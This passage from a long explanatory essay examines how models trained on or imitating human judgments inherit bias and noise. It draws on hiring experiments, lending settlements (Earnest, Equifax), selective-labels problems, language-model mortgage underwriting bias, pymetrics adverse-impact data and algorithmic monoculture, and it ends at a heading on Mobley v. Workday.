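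Prospect's *Signal failure* objects that the equation cannot apply to judgments with no true answer. The book acknowledges this limit, yet criminal sentencing is one of its main examples. In a sentencing study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Prospect accepts that such variation is unfair. The case for consistency in sentencing has to rest on equal treatment, because nobody can show that the average sentence is the right one.

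A post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, a Columbia University blog, criticises the book for ignoring earlier work on variation in statistics and economics and for relying on weak evidence. It accepts that the authors had found something interesting. The criticism doesn't overturn the insurer's figures, but they come from one company and don't show how noisy experts are in general.

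### Can noisy decisions teach a model to be less biased?

A model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested this at a large company hiring software engineers. Human screeners normally read the résumés and chose whom to interview. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applications. The model gave around 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and the rest went to the screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

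About 30% of the 800 were applicants the model approved but the screeners would have rejected. They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than applicants both had approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those hired were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no previous experience. The exact figures need caution because the draft leaves some results blank and covers one job at one company. However, random assignment makes the comparison unusually strong.

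Cowgill attributes this to the screeners' inconsistency, which worked as an accidental experiment. Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between a graduate of a famous college and one of an obscure college. Unknown to them, 60% of the obscure-college graduates would pass the interview, but only 20% of the famous-college graduates would. The recruiters prefer famous colleges, but in 30 out of 100 cases they choose the other applicant because of a passing mood. The company's records then show 18 offers to obscure-college graduates (60% of 30) and 14 to famous-college graduates (20% of 70). A model trained on those records favours the obscure college every time, and the share of interviews that end in an offer rises from 32% to 60%.

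If the recruiters choose the obscure-college graduate only 10 times in 100, the records show 6 offers to obscure-college graduates and 18 to famous-college graduates. The model then favours the famous college every time, and the success rate falls from 24% to 20%. The model is worse than the biased recruiters here because it removes their occasional good choices. For it to favour the obscure college instead, the recruiters would have to choose that college's graduates more than 25 times in 100. If the pass rates were closer, say 25% and 20%, that threshold would be about 44, so large misjudgments are easier to correct than small ones.

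The argument also depends on what the model predicts. If the company had trained it on whom the recruiters chose to interview, the records would show 30 against 70 and the model would copy the bias. Cowgill's model predicted job offers, which also depended on how applicants performed at interview, so it was only partly a model of the screeners and could do better than they did.

Biased interviewers can also make the process fail. If they unfairly failed more than two-thirds of the obscure-college graduates who deserved to pass, fewer than 20% of all the obscure-college graduates they interviewed would pass, and the famous college would look better no matter how randomly the recruiters chose whom to interview. The recruiters' lapses must also be unrelated to ability. If they sent only the most impressive obscure-college graduates to interviews, the model could overrate the others.

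Experts may be especially poor sources of training data. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that their decisions may be too consistent to show what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Once a model replaces human screeners, their inconsistent choices no longer provide this evidence, so the model may have no way to detect whether the best applicants have started coming from somewhere else.

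A more recent field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI tool for assessing job interviews predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. This is good evidence that AI can outperform recruiters, but it doesn't show that a model of a recruiter can, because a tool trained on information other than recruiters' judgments could do better for a different reason.

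Goldberg's formulas had 11 weights, too few to reproduce an odd exception that a psychologist made for one kind of patient. A language model trained to imitate an expert can learn such exceptions, including ones that reflect real expertise, so it could be a better copy than a linear formula. It could also pick up more of the expert's quirks, and if it is trained on few examples, it might learn some of the random variation in the expert's judgments.

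### Does consistency help if the judge is wrong?

Collins, in a blog post on Kahneman's work, compares bias and noise to faults in a bathroom scale. A biased decision with little noise will always be wrong, but one with a lot of noise may occasionally be right by luck. A seasonal worker at the bank could get lucky in this way by getting an officer other than number 17.

Defenders of encoding reply that people can inspect a model and correct its error once for everyone. For example, changing the target of the hospital tool that predicted cost removed most of the racial gap.

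However, Cowgill warns that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal whom it helps. A model that deducts 5 points for inexperience may seem to hurt beginners, but it helps them if the screeners it replaced deducted the equivalent of 20. In the hiring experiment, the weights often suggested the opposite of the model's actual effect on applicants. Judging a model therefore requires comparing its decisions with those people would otherwise have made.

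People may also abandon a model after seeing it make an error. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. The hospital stopped using the formula because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to do better. The clinicians presumably made more errors, but theirs were harder to see.

### When is each side right?

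A model's consistent error can be corrected only if someone can find it, which usually requires a record of what happened to people. Goldberg and Camerer recommend models of judges mainly for situations where no such record exists, which is also where a consistently wrong judge is hardest to catch. Where good records exist, there is less reason to copy a judge. In Goldberg's study, the best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.46 with them, compared with 0.31 for the average model of a psychologist.

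When there are no outcome records, modeling the judge is a reasonable choice if the judge is erratic, the form contains most of the relevant facts, and the judge is right about which of them count for or against a person. Giving those facts equal weight may work as well or better. The objection to modeling the judge is stronger if the judge has useful knowledge that the form leaves out, or treats a good sign as a bad one.

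The answer also depends on what the model replaces. Goldberg mainly compared each psychologist with a model of that same psychologist, and the model was usually more accurate. But the average model was less accurate than the 29 psychologists' combined ratings. If officer 17 would otherwise decide every application himself, replacing him with a model of his judgment changes almost nothing for seasonal workers, since he already refuses them. But if the model replaces a hundred officers, nearly all seasonal workers lose loans they would otherwise have received.

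## What has happened in lending?

Lenders rarely explain publicly how they build their models, so some of the best evidence about the human judgments built into them comes from legal settlements. In July 2025 Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had accused it of, among other things, basing its models on arbitrary human choices. No court has ruled on the allegations. Earnest denies them and denies that it broke any law.

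### Earnest's underwriters and their models

Earnest's models gave each applicant a score, which led to a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policy, underwriters, the staff who decide on applications, needed approval from a senior credit officer or committee to depart from a recommendation. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the filing that sets out the settlement, underwriters in practice overrode the models at their own discretion until 2018. They had no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording overrides.

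The underwriters worked from a five-page list of factors, with no guidance on how to weigh them. Some believed that certain careers and degrees predicted a high income, so an applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount that the score did not support. The attorney general alleges that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments.

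Without records, Earnest also lost some useful evidence. Whenever an underwriter approved someone the model would have refused, the company could later see whether that person repaid. With a list of these exceptions, Earnest could have tested the model and the underwriters together, much as Cowgill's hiring model learned from screeners' inconsistent choices which applicants they had underrated.

The refinancing model began as a scorecard, a formula whose variables and weights people choose by hand. The attorney general alleges that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the chosen variables predicted default. Earnest began making new student loans in 2019, and allegedly designed the model for these, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan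 Lender* (2025), describes Earnest as training its models on arbitrary human decisions, which obscures an important difference between the two models. The choice of variables for the scorecard encoded a judgment about what matters, but only the newer model, if the allegation is right, was designed to imitate the decisions people had made.

One variable in the refinancing model was the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and payment record, but 3% of borrowers from one nurse's college default and 12% from the other's. The second nurse loses points because more of the other borrowers from that nurse's college defaulted. Earnest used this variable until September 2017, and the attorney general alleges that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The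 filing gives no approval rates and no count of the people affected, so the size of the effect is unknown. The variable might still have predicted default quite well, since the allegation concerns its effect on applicants rather than its accuracy.

Earnest also had a rule that did not depend on a score. Until June 2023, its software automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents. It refused them before they had submitted a full application, so even a doctor on a work visa with a high salary and no debts would have been rejected.

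US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. Earnest's staff chose these reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational variables the models used. The attorney general alleges that staff picked another reason when the real one was missing. The software that generated reasons also sometimes failed to produce one, and an employee then had to explain the model's decision without knowing how the model had reached it. An applicant who had lost points because of a college's default rate could therefore get a letter giving a different reason, and would not know what to dispute.

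Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the cohort default rate and a similar variable for school rank, and it must drop the green-card rule. It must test its models every year for unfair effects. It must also keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and, for loans it makes, the repayment history.

The complaint about college default rates relies on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful because it hurts one group more than another, even if the lender did not intend it. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing this principle in August 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other federal agencies. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes an October lawsuit over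 the CFPB's weakening of its fair-lending rules. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Massachusetts also accused Earnest of violating the state's own consumer protection law, which the federal changes do not repeal.

### A wrong date on Equifax's server

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sells credit scores to lenders. In 2022, a coding error caused it to send out millions of wrong scores and wrong credit details. The case shows that automation can repeat an error on a large scale even when nobody has misjudged a borrower.

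On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), the change put "test code" into live use, and some scoring models began using a fixed date instead of the current one. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit checks in the past month as examples of figures that could be wrong.

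If the server had treated every day as 1 March 2021, a credit card opened in March 2017 would have looked four years old instead of five. Scoring models usually reward a long history, so its owner's score might have fallen. Someone who had applied for several loans in the past two weeks might have gained, because those applications would not have counted as recent. Many people's scores would not have changed.

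The server began returning unexpected scores. Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change, and fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). An industry source told National Mortgage Professional that lenders first heard about the problem around 20 May, six weeks after the repair. Equifax has always maintained that the information in people's credit reports did not change. That is a reasonable point in its defence, but it also means people who checked their own reports would have found nothing wrong.

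Published counts of the people affected range from 139,000 to about 4 million, mainly because they count different things.

| People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| About 4 million | Anyone for whom Equifax reported a score or other credit detail that differed at all from the correct one |
| Over 600,000 | People whose score was too low by 10 points or more |
| Fewer than 300,000 | People seeking credit whose score shifted by 25 points or more |
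| 139,000 | People whose score fell by 25 points or more |

The largest figure comes from the class-action lawsuit. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers rises as well as falls in scores, and includes people whose credit details changed even if their score did not. The CFPB's order gives the figures of 600,000 and 139,000, which count only falls. The figure of fewer than 300,000 comes from a statement Equifax published in August 2022 (Equifax, 2022). The statement referred to a "shift", which could include rises, and this may be why its limit is so much higher than the CFPB's count of large falls.

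Counts of the people affected also depend on which credit checks they include. Equifax estimated that about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania who were seeking credit had their scores lowered. The state's attorney general noted that this estimate left out an unknown number of people whose files had received only a "soft" check, which does not affect a score.

None of these figures shows how many people lost a loan or paid more for one. A 10-point fall makes no difference to someone 50 points above a lender's cutoff, but it can lead the lender to reject someone who was 5 points above it. The CFPB said only that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

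The financial consequences took four years to arrive. Equifax settled with Pennsylvania for $485,000 in March 2024. In January 2025, the CFPB ordered it to pay a $15 million penalty, according to the agency's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. That penalty covered Equifax's poor handling of disputes and identity theft as well as the scoring error. Equifax settled with New York for $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. It admitted no wrongdoing in any of these settlements.

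The class settlement, filed in August 2026, is for $100 million. ConsumerAffairs reports that a judge gave it preliminary approval on 17 August and will hold a final hearing on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies liability here too. Everyone who makes a valid claim will get the same amount, according to *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026), so someone whose score fell by 40 points would get as much as someone whose score didn't change. If all 4 million people claimed, each would receive at most $25, before lawyers' fees and other costs.

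Some people got more direct help. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax* reports that Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and that dozens did so.

Equifax's error was unusually easy to find and measure because there was a right answer. Equifax could rerun its calculations with the correct date and compare the results person by person. Earnest could not have done the same for its use of college default rates, because correcting the code would not show what each applicant's score should have been. The nearest substitute is to check who repays, but lenders can only do that for the people they lend to.

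### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

A lender finds out which of its loans go bad, but rarely which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, and those labels are then used to train or test the next model.

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants. Of these, 8,000 have long credit histories and would default at a rate of 5%, while 2,000 have short histories and would default at a rate of 8%. The lender makes money on any group with a default rate below 10%, so it should lend to everyone. But its founder is convinced that 30% of people with short histories default, so the lender's model refuses them all.

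At the end of the loan term, the lender compares the model's predictions with what happened. The model predicted 400 defaults among the people who got loans, and 400 of them defaulted, so it looks perfect. But the lender also turned away 1,840 people who would have repaid, and its records contain no evidence that the founder is wrong. A lender that corrects only the mistakes it can see will tend to become too strict.

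The records can also lead a model to underestimate risk. Suppose the lender's officers had approved 200 of the people with short histories, choosing those with a wealthy relative who could help, and only four had defaulted. If the officers did not record the relatives in the files, a model trained on those files will estimate a 2% risk for anyone with a short history. The lender then offers cheap loans to all 2,000, expecting 40 people to default, but 160 do.

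Lenders call their attempts to correct for this *reject inference*. One method gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but it cannot help if the lender has never approved anyone similar. Another method uses the existing model to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, then adds those guesses to the training data. In the example, that would add 2,000 records based on the founder's belief and make the belief look better supported.

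Crook and Banasik (2004) tested such methods in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* They used data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, so they could check the results against real repayments. They found that extrapolating from accepted applicants was harmless but useless, that reweighting could make predictions worse, and that even an ideal correction would often have improved the model only modestly. The last finding is about overall accuracy, so it could hide an error like officer 17's.

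Lenders can also check with a credit bureau whether the people they refused got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. This provides real outcomes, but only for people another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms. If every lender uses the same score, there may be few such people.

The most direct solution is to approve some of the rejected applicants at random. If the lender in the example made 100 such loans and eight people defaulted, the true default rate would probably be between about 4% and 15%. This would show that the founder's figure of 30% was wrong, but not that the rate was below 10%. The test would be profitable at an 8% default rate. If the founder had been right, the lender would have lost money on about 30 loans, and some of those borrowers would have ended up worse off than if they had been refused.

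Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested a method that needs no new loans. Suppose a bank assigns applications to officers at random, and one officer approves 90 in every 100 while a stricter one approves 70. The bank takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and has the model reject the 20 it rates riskiest. It can then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the stricter officer's 70. The bank still learns nothing about the ten people whom even the lenient officer refused. The method also requires several officers who differ in strictness, so a bank should use it before a model replaces them.

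### Who gets the least reliable scores?

Refusals also leave later lenders with little information about a person, because someone who cannot borrow cannot build a record of repaying loans.

Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the effects of such gaps in *How Costly Is Noise?*, using credit records for tens of millions of Americans. They use "noise" to mean that a score predicts default imprecisely, not that judges disagree. They found that scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people on low incomes. Most of the difference came from thin credit files. A better formula, or a separate one for each group, would have done little to remove it.

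Imprecise scores hurt reliable borrowers in particular. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% chance of default, a lender accepts anyone below 6%, and two applicants each have a true risk of 4%. One has 15 years of records, which bring the lender's estimate down to 5%. The other has only a year of equally good records, which bring it down to 8%. The lender refuses the second applicant even though it applied the same rule to both and made no arithmetic mistake.

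In a simulation of the US mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates for disadvantaged groups. This suggests that removing biased judgments from a scoring formula would leave much of the inequality in place, because the scores would still be based on less information for some people than for others.

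### Do loan officers improve on the model?

Earnest's underwriters presumably thought they could spot good borrowers whom the model undervalued. Field evidence on leaving such decisions to people is mixed.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a randomised experiment with about 140,000 car loan applications. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The researchers attributed the differences to conflicts of interest among the human underwriters and to the difficulty of analysing complicated loans. Because applications were randomly assigned to the algorithm, this is strong evidence, though only about average performance.

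Even when a model decides whether to approve a loan, loan officers can influence the decision through the facts they enter. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined more than 240,000 applications at a European bank that relied on an automated rating. When an application fell just short of the cutoff, officers tended to change the inputs and run the model again. Loans that went through more of these attempts were more likely to default, so the officers were not simply correcting the model's mistakes.

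Removing discretion can also reduce discrimination. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. After small banks automated their processing, they made a larger share of these loans to Black-owned businesses, and the increase was greater in places with more racial hostility. The result is easier to interpret because the guarantee gave banks little reason to worry about default. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about ordinary lending, where software has to predict who will repay and someone has to choose what it learns from.

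### Language models as underwriters

A general-purpose language model can assess a loan application without training on a lender's records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this with real US mortgage applications. They paired versions of the same application that differed only in whether they described the applicant as Black or White, and also varied the credit score. They asked models from several companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

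The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than an otherwise identical White applicant to have the same chance of approval. The gap was widest for applicants with low scores. The models' recommendations also tracked real lenders' decisions closely, although nobody had trained them for the task. They may have learned lenders' habits from text about lending, which would make them something like models of the judge. The experiment could not show what caused the gap.

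When the researchers added an instruction to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. This is encouraging, but it also shows that lending decisions can depend heavily on one sentence in a prompt.

The test used models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the 120-point figure doesn't show how a current model would behave. The test also stated each applicant's race. A real application is more likely to indicate it indirectly, through a name, an address or a college, and an instruction that works when race is stated may work less well when the model can only infer it.

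## What has happened in hiring?

Employers have even less evidence to work from than lenders, because no single record shows who is a good employee. Many screening tools therefore start from the employer's past judgments about whom to hire.

### How an employer's judgment enters a screening tool

The hiring-software company pymetrics used short online games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), it used the results to build a model for each client, with at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include.

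Suppose a sales manager likes to hire former athletes, who make up 35 of the 50 examples. One of the games involves inflating balloons without popping them. If athletes take more risks in this game than other people, the model will give risky play a higher score, whether or not taking risks helps anyone sell. The negative examples don't correct this, because they are random people rather than salespeople who failed. The model learns what sets the staff apart from everyone else, including traits that reflect the manager's hiring preferences.

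Amazon ran into a similar problem with a résumé tool it began building in 2014. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the tool rated applicants from one to five stars and was trained on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to these terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bommasani describes it as a tool that Amazon almost deployed.

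A hand-written rule can do the same damage without any training data. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman was rejected, applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. Her two applications were a *counterfactual pair*, two cases that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

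Her test worked because the rule was simple and depended on a fact she could change. An applicant who fails a balloon game has no comparable way to find out why.

### Adverse impact in four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics's models recommended about 58% of applicants. Employers could still consider the others, but were unlikely to because each position received an average of 2,404 applications. The researchers therefore counted "do not recommend" as a rejection.

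Under US guidance, a selection process has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for White applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

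An average like this can hide a severe gap. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. Nine of the models each recommend 55 Black and 58 White applicants, and the tenth recommends 30 Black and 60 White applicants. In total, the models recommend 525 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 582 of the 1,000 White applicants, so the overall ratio is again 90%, although Black applicants to the tenth position are half as likely to be recommended as White applicants. The gap is even easier to miss if other positions favour the group that loses out. Bana gave Smith the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs.

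US rules assess adverse impact job by job, and when the researchers did this they found many positions below the limit.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the rate had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

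By the same test, four of 877 positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. These counts are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the number of people affected. The gaps could be larger or smaller among those who did not answer.

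The games did not ask for a name, age, race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers found that it had built the seven models they inspected under a constraint meant to do this. Gaps may have remained because the people on whom pymetrics checked a model differed from those who later applied. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a stand-in for race. A friend had pointed out to her that risk looks very different to someone at the poverty line. She also thinks the workforces that supplied the positive examples were probably not very diverse. The study did not test either idea, and she told Smith that it contains no causal evidence.

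Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the test serves a real business need, and the researchers could not tell whether an equally useful model with smaller gaps was available. Their result is much stronger as a criticism of how companies audit these tools. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, yet the city's official worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

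### Who gets rejected everywhere?

*Systemic rejection* occurs when every organisation an applicant applies to rejects them. Critics expect this to be the main harm to individuals from algorithmic monoculture, in which organisations share the same model or closely related ones. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, would produce more uniform outcomes for each person. The effect could therefore appear even when employers use different software.

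At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so anyone rejected by one of these models would get the same score at another company that used it. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model. More often, different models scored an applicant using the same information, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues judged whether systemic rejection was unusually common by comparing it with an independence baseline, the rate expected by chance. They calculated the baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions a person applied to. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. This is the chance that three different people, picked at random and sent to one position each, would all be rejected.

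Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected by all ten. The average rejection rate was a little under half. If every position rejected exactly half its applicants and the decisions were independent, those figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers calculated a baseline for independent decisions from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was well above it for every number of applications. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The 10% is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 of 35,700 people.

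The researchers then applied the same calculation to an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). The researchers treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant.

| Applications by one fictitious person | Rejected everywhere, if decisions were independent | Actually rejected everywhere |
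|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Here the baseline fit well, with differences no larger than chance would produce. With four applications each, systemic rejection was nearly three times as common as at pymetrics, because the companies contacted only about a quarter of the fictitious applicants. The pymetrics evidence therefore shows that the same people were rejected repeatedly more often than the rejection rates would predict, but not that they faced worse odds than they would have elsewhere.

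### Are the same people rejected for good reason?

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. A simpler explanation is that some applicants are less suited to the jobs.

Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer independently rejects 30% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones. Each employer rejects 50% of applicants overall, so the baseline for four applications is about 6%. The true rate of systemic rejection is the average of 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, or about 12%. For ten applications, the true rate is 1.4%, against a baseline of 0.1%. The employers in this example share no model and make no errors in common.

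The fictitious résumés cannot rule this out. Kline and colleagues designed them to be equally appealing to each employer, apart from the traits they were testing, so the résumés had few differences in suitability that could make the same applicant fail repeatedly. Real applicants might well have exceeded the baseline even if every employer had used its own recruiters. The two sets of data also covered different kinds of job. A better comparison would send the same real applicants to several unrelated screening systems.

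The study did not measure whether the scores predicted job performance. Some of the systemic rejections were sound decisions that several employers would have reached separately if the scores did predict it; otherwise, the same people were losing chances for no good reason. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this gap affects their finding about repeated rejection, though not the one about adverse impact.

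Shared measurement may account for some of the excess, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. Someone who plays the games with a fever may do badly, and every pymetrics model that assesses them during that time will use those results. With separate interviews, one bad day would affect only one application. Reuse turns occasion noise into an error repeated across employers. Nobody has published how much of the excess comes from this.

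### Would applying more widely help?

Because the models always give the same score for the same game results, Bommasani and colleagues could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They sampled 1,000 applicants, obtained complete results for 939, and ran those results through 495 models. No applicant was rejected by all 495 models, and the least successful was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%.

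People do not apply for every job, so the researchers also built a more realistic list of models for each applicant. It contained the models that had screened the applicant, plus any model that shared an applicant with one of those. Applicants had faced 1.23 models on average, and the lists averaged 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each list. The share of applicants rejected every time did not fall below 0.1% until 25 draws, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

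By this measure, 25 applications protected an applicant about as well as 10 independent ones would have. That is a considerable loss, but much less extreme than the case of officer 17, where reapplying achieved nothing. This figure is an average, and results varied widely between people. The least successful applicant would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models if they were chosen at random from the 495. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter might look at, so getting an interview would take more applications.

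The replay is evidence against the suggestion that people were rejected everywhere only because they applied for a narrow set of unsuitable jobs. But it does not distinguish shared errors from real differences in ability, since a strong applicant would also do well across many models.

### How a more accurate model can leave every employer worse off

Monoculture may also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared model and still hire worse staff as a group.

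In a simple example, two employers each have one vacancy, and one applicant in a large pool is outstanding. The employers choose in random order. Each has its own recruiters, who identify the outstanding applicant half the time, independently of the other employer's recruiters. Both employers could instead buy the same model, which identifies this person 70% of the time. An employer that misses the outstanding applicant hires someone ordinary.

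With separate recruiters, the outstanding applicant goes unhired only if both teams overlook them, which happens 25% of the time. The chance that someone hires the applicant is therefore 75%, or 37.5% for each employer.

Now one employer buys the model. When that employer chooses first, it succeeds 70% of the time. When it chooses second, the outstanding applicant is still available half the time, so it succeeds 35% of the time. Its average rises to 52.5%. Its competitor's average falls to 32.5%, because the outstanding applicant is less often still available when the competitor chooses second.

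| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the first uses the model | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Both use the model | 35% | 35% |

The second employer can raise its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 32.5% to 35% by buying the model too. But if the model misses that applicant for the first employer, it also misses them for the second. The chance that either employer hires the applicant falls from 75% to 70%, and both are worse off than when they began. Neither gains by going back to its recruiters while the other keeps the model.

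The trap arises only if the model is right between two-thirds and 75% of the time. Above that range, sharing the model would be better for both employers, and below it, one of them would do better to keep its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists under several standard assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Their result shows that the trap is possible, but the pymetrics data cannot show whether it happened, because they don't measure how good the hires were.

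### When is an arbitrary rejection a wrong?

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason usually does not wrong that person. Arbitrary decisions are common, and the applicant can try another employer. In their view, the moral problem arises when the same algorithm, or several algorithms built on the same data, arbitrarily shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

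This explains why officer 17's habit becomes more serious when banks encode it, even though the number of errors stays the same. The argument would apply equally to people whom no discrimination law protects, such as those rejected for the way they pop balloons.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that rejection by one employer need not mean rejection by all, even if they share a ranking. Suppose three employers, each with one vacancy, rank five applicants in the same order. The first hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and the third hires the one after that. The person ranked second is rejected by the first employer but hired by the second. Two people end up without work, the same number as if every employer had its own ranking, though they may be different people.

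This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must put more people out of work, but it applies less well when a screening tool has a fixed cutoff. At pymetrics, an applicant needed a score above 0.5, and a score of 0.4 did not rise as other applicants found jobs. Employers could lower the cutoff if they ran short of candidates, but with more than 2,000 applicants per position they would seldom need to.

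Monoculture may also do more harm by repeatedly rejecting the same people, even if the total number of rejections stays the same. Twelve people who are each out of work for a month can probably cope better than one person who is out of work for a year, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes later employers warier.

Creel and Hellman's argument applies only to arbitrary rejections. A person who fails the eyesight test for pilots is shut out of a whole profession, but for a reason related to the work. Whether pymetrics's systemic rejections were wrong in Creel and Hellman's sense therefore depends on how well its games predicted job performance, which remains unknown.

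### Mobley v. Workday

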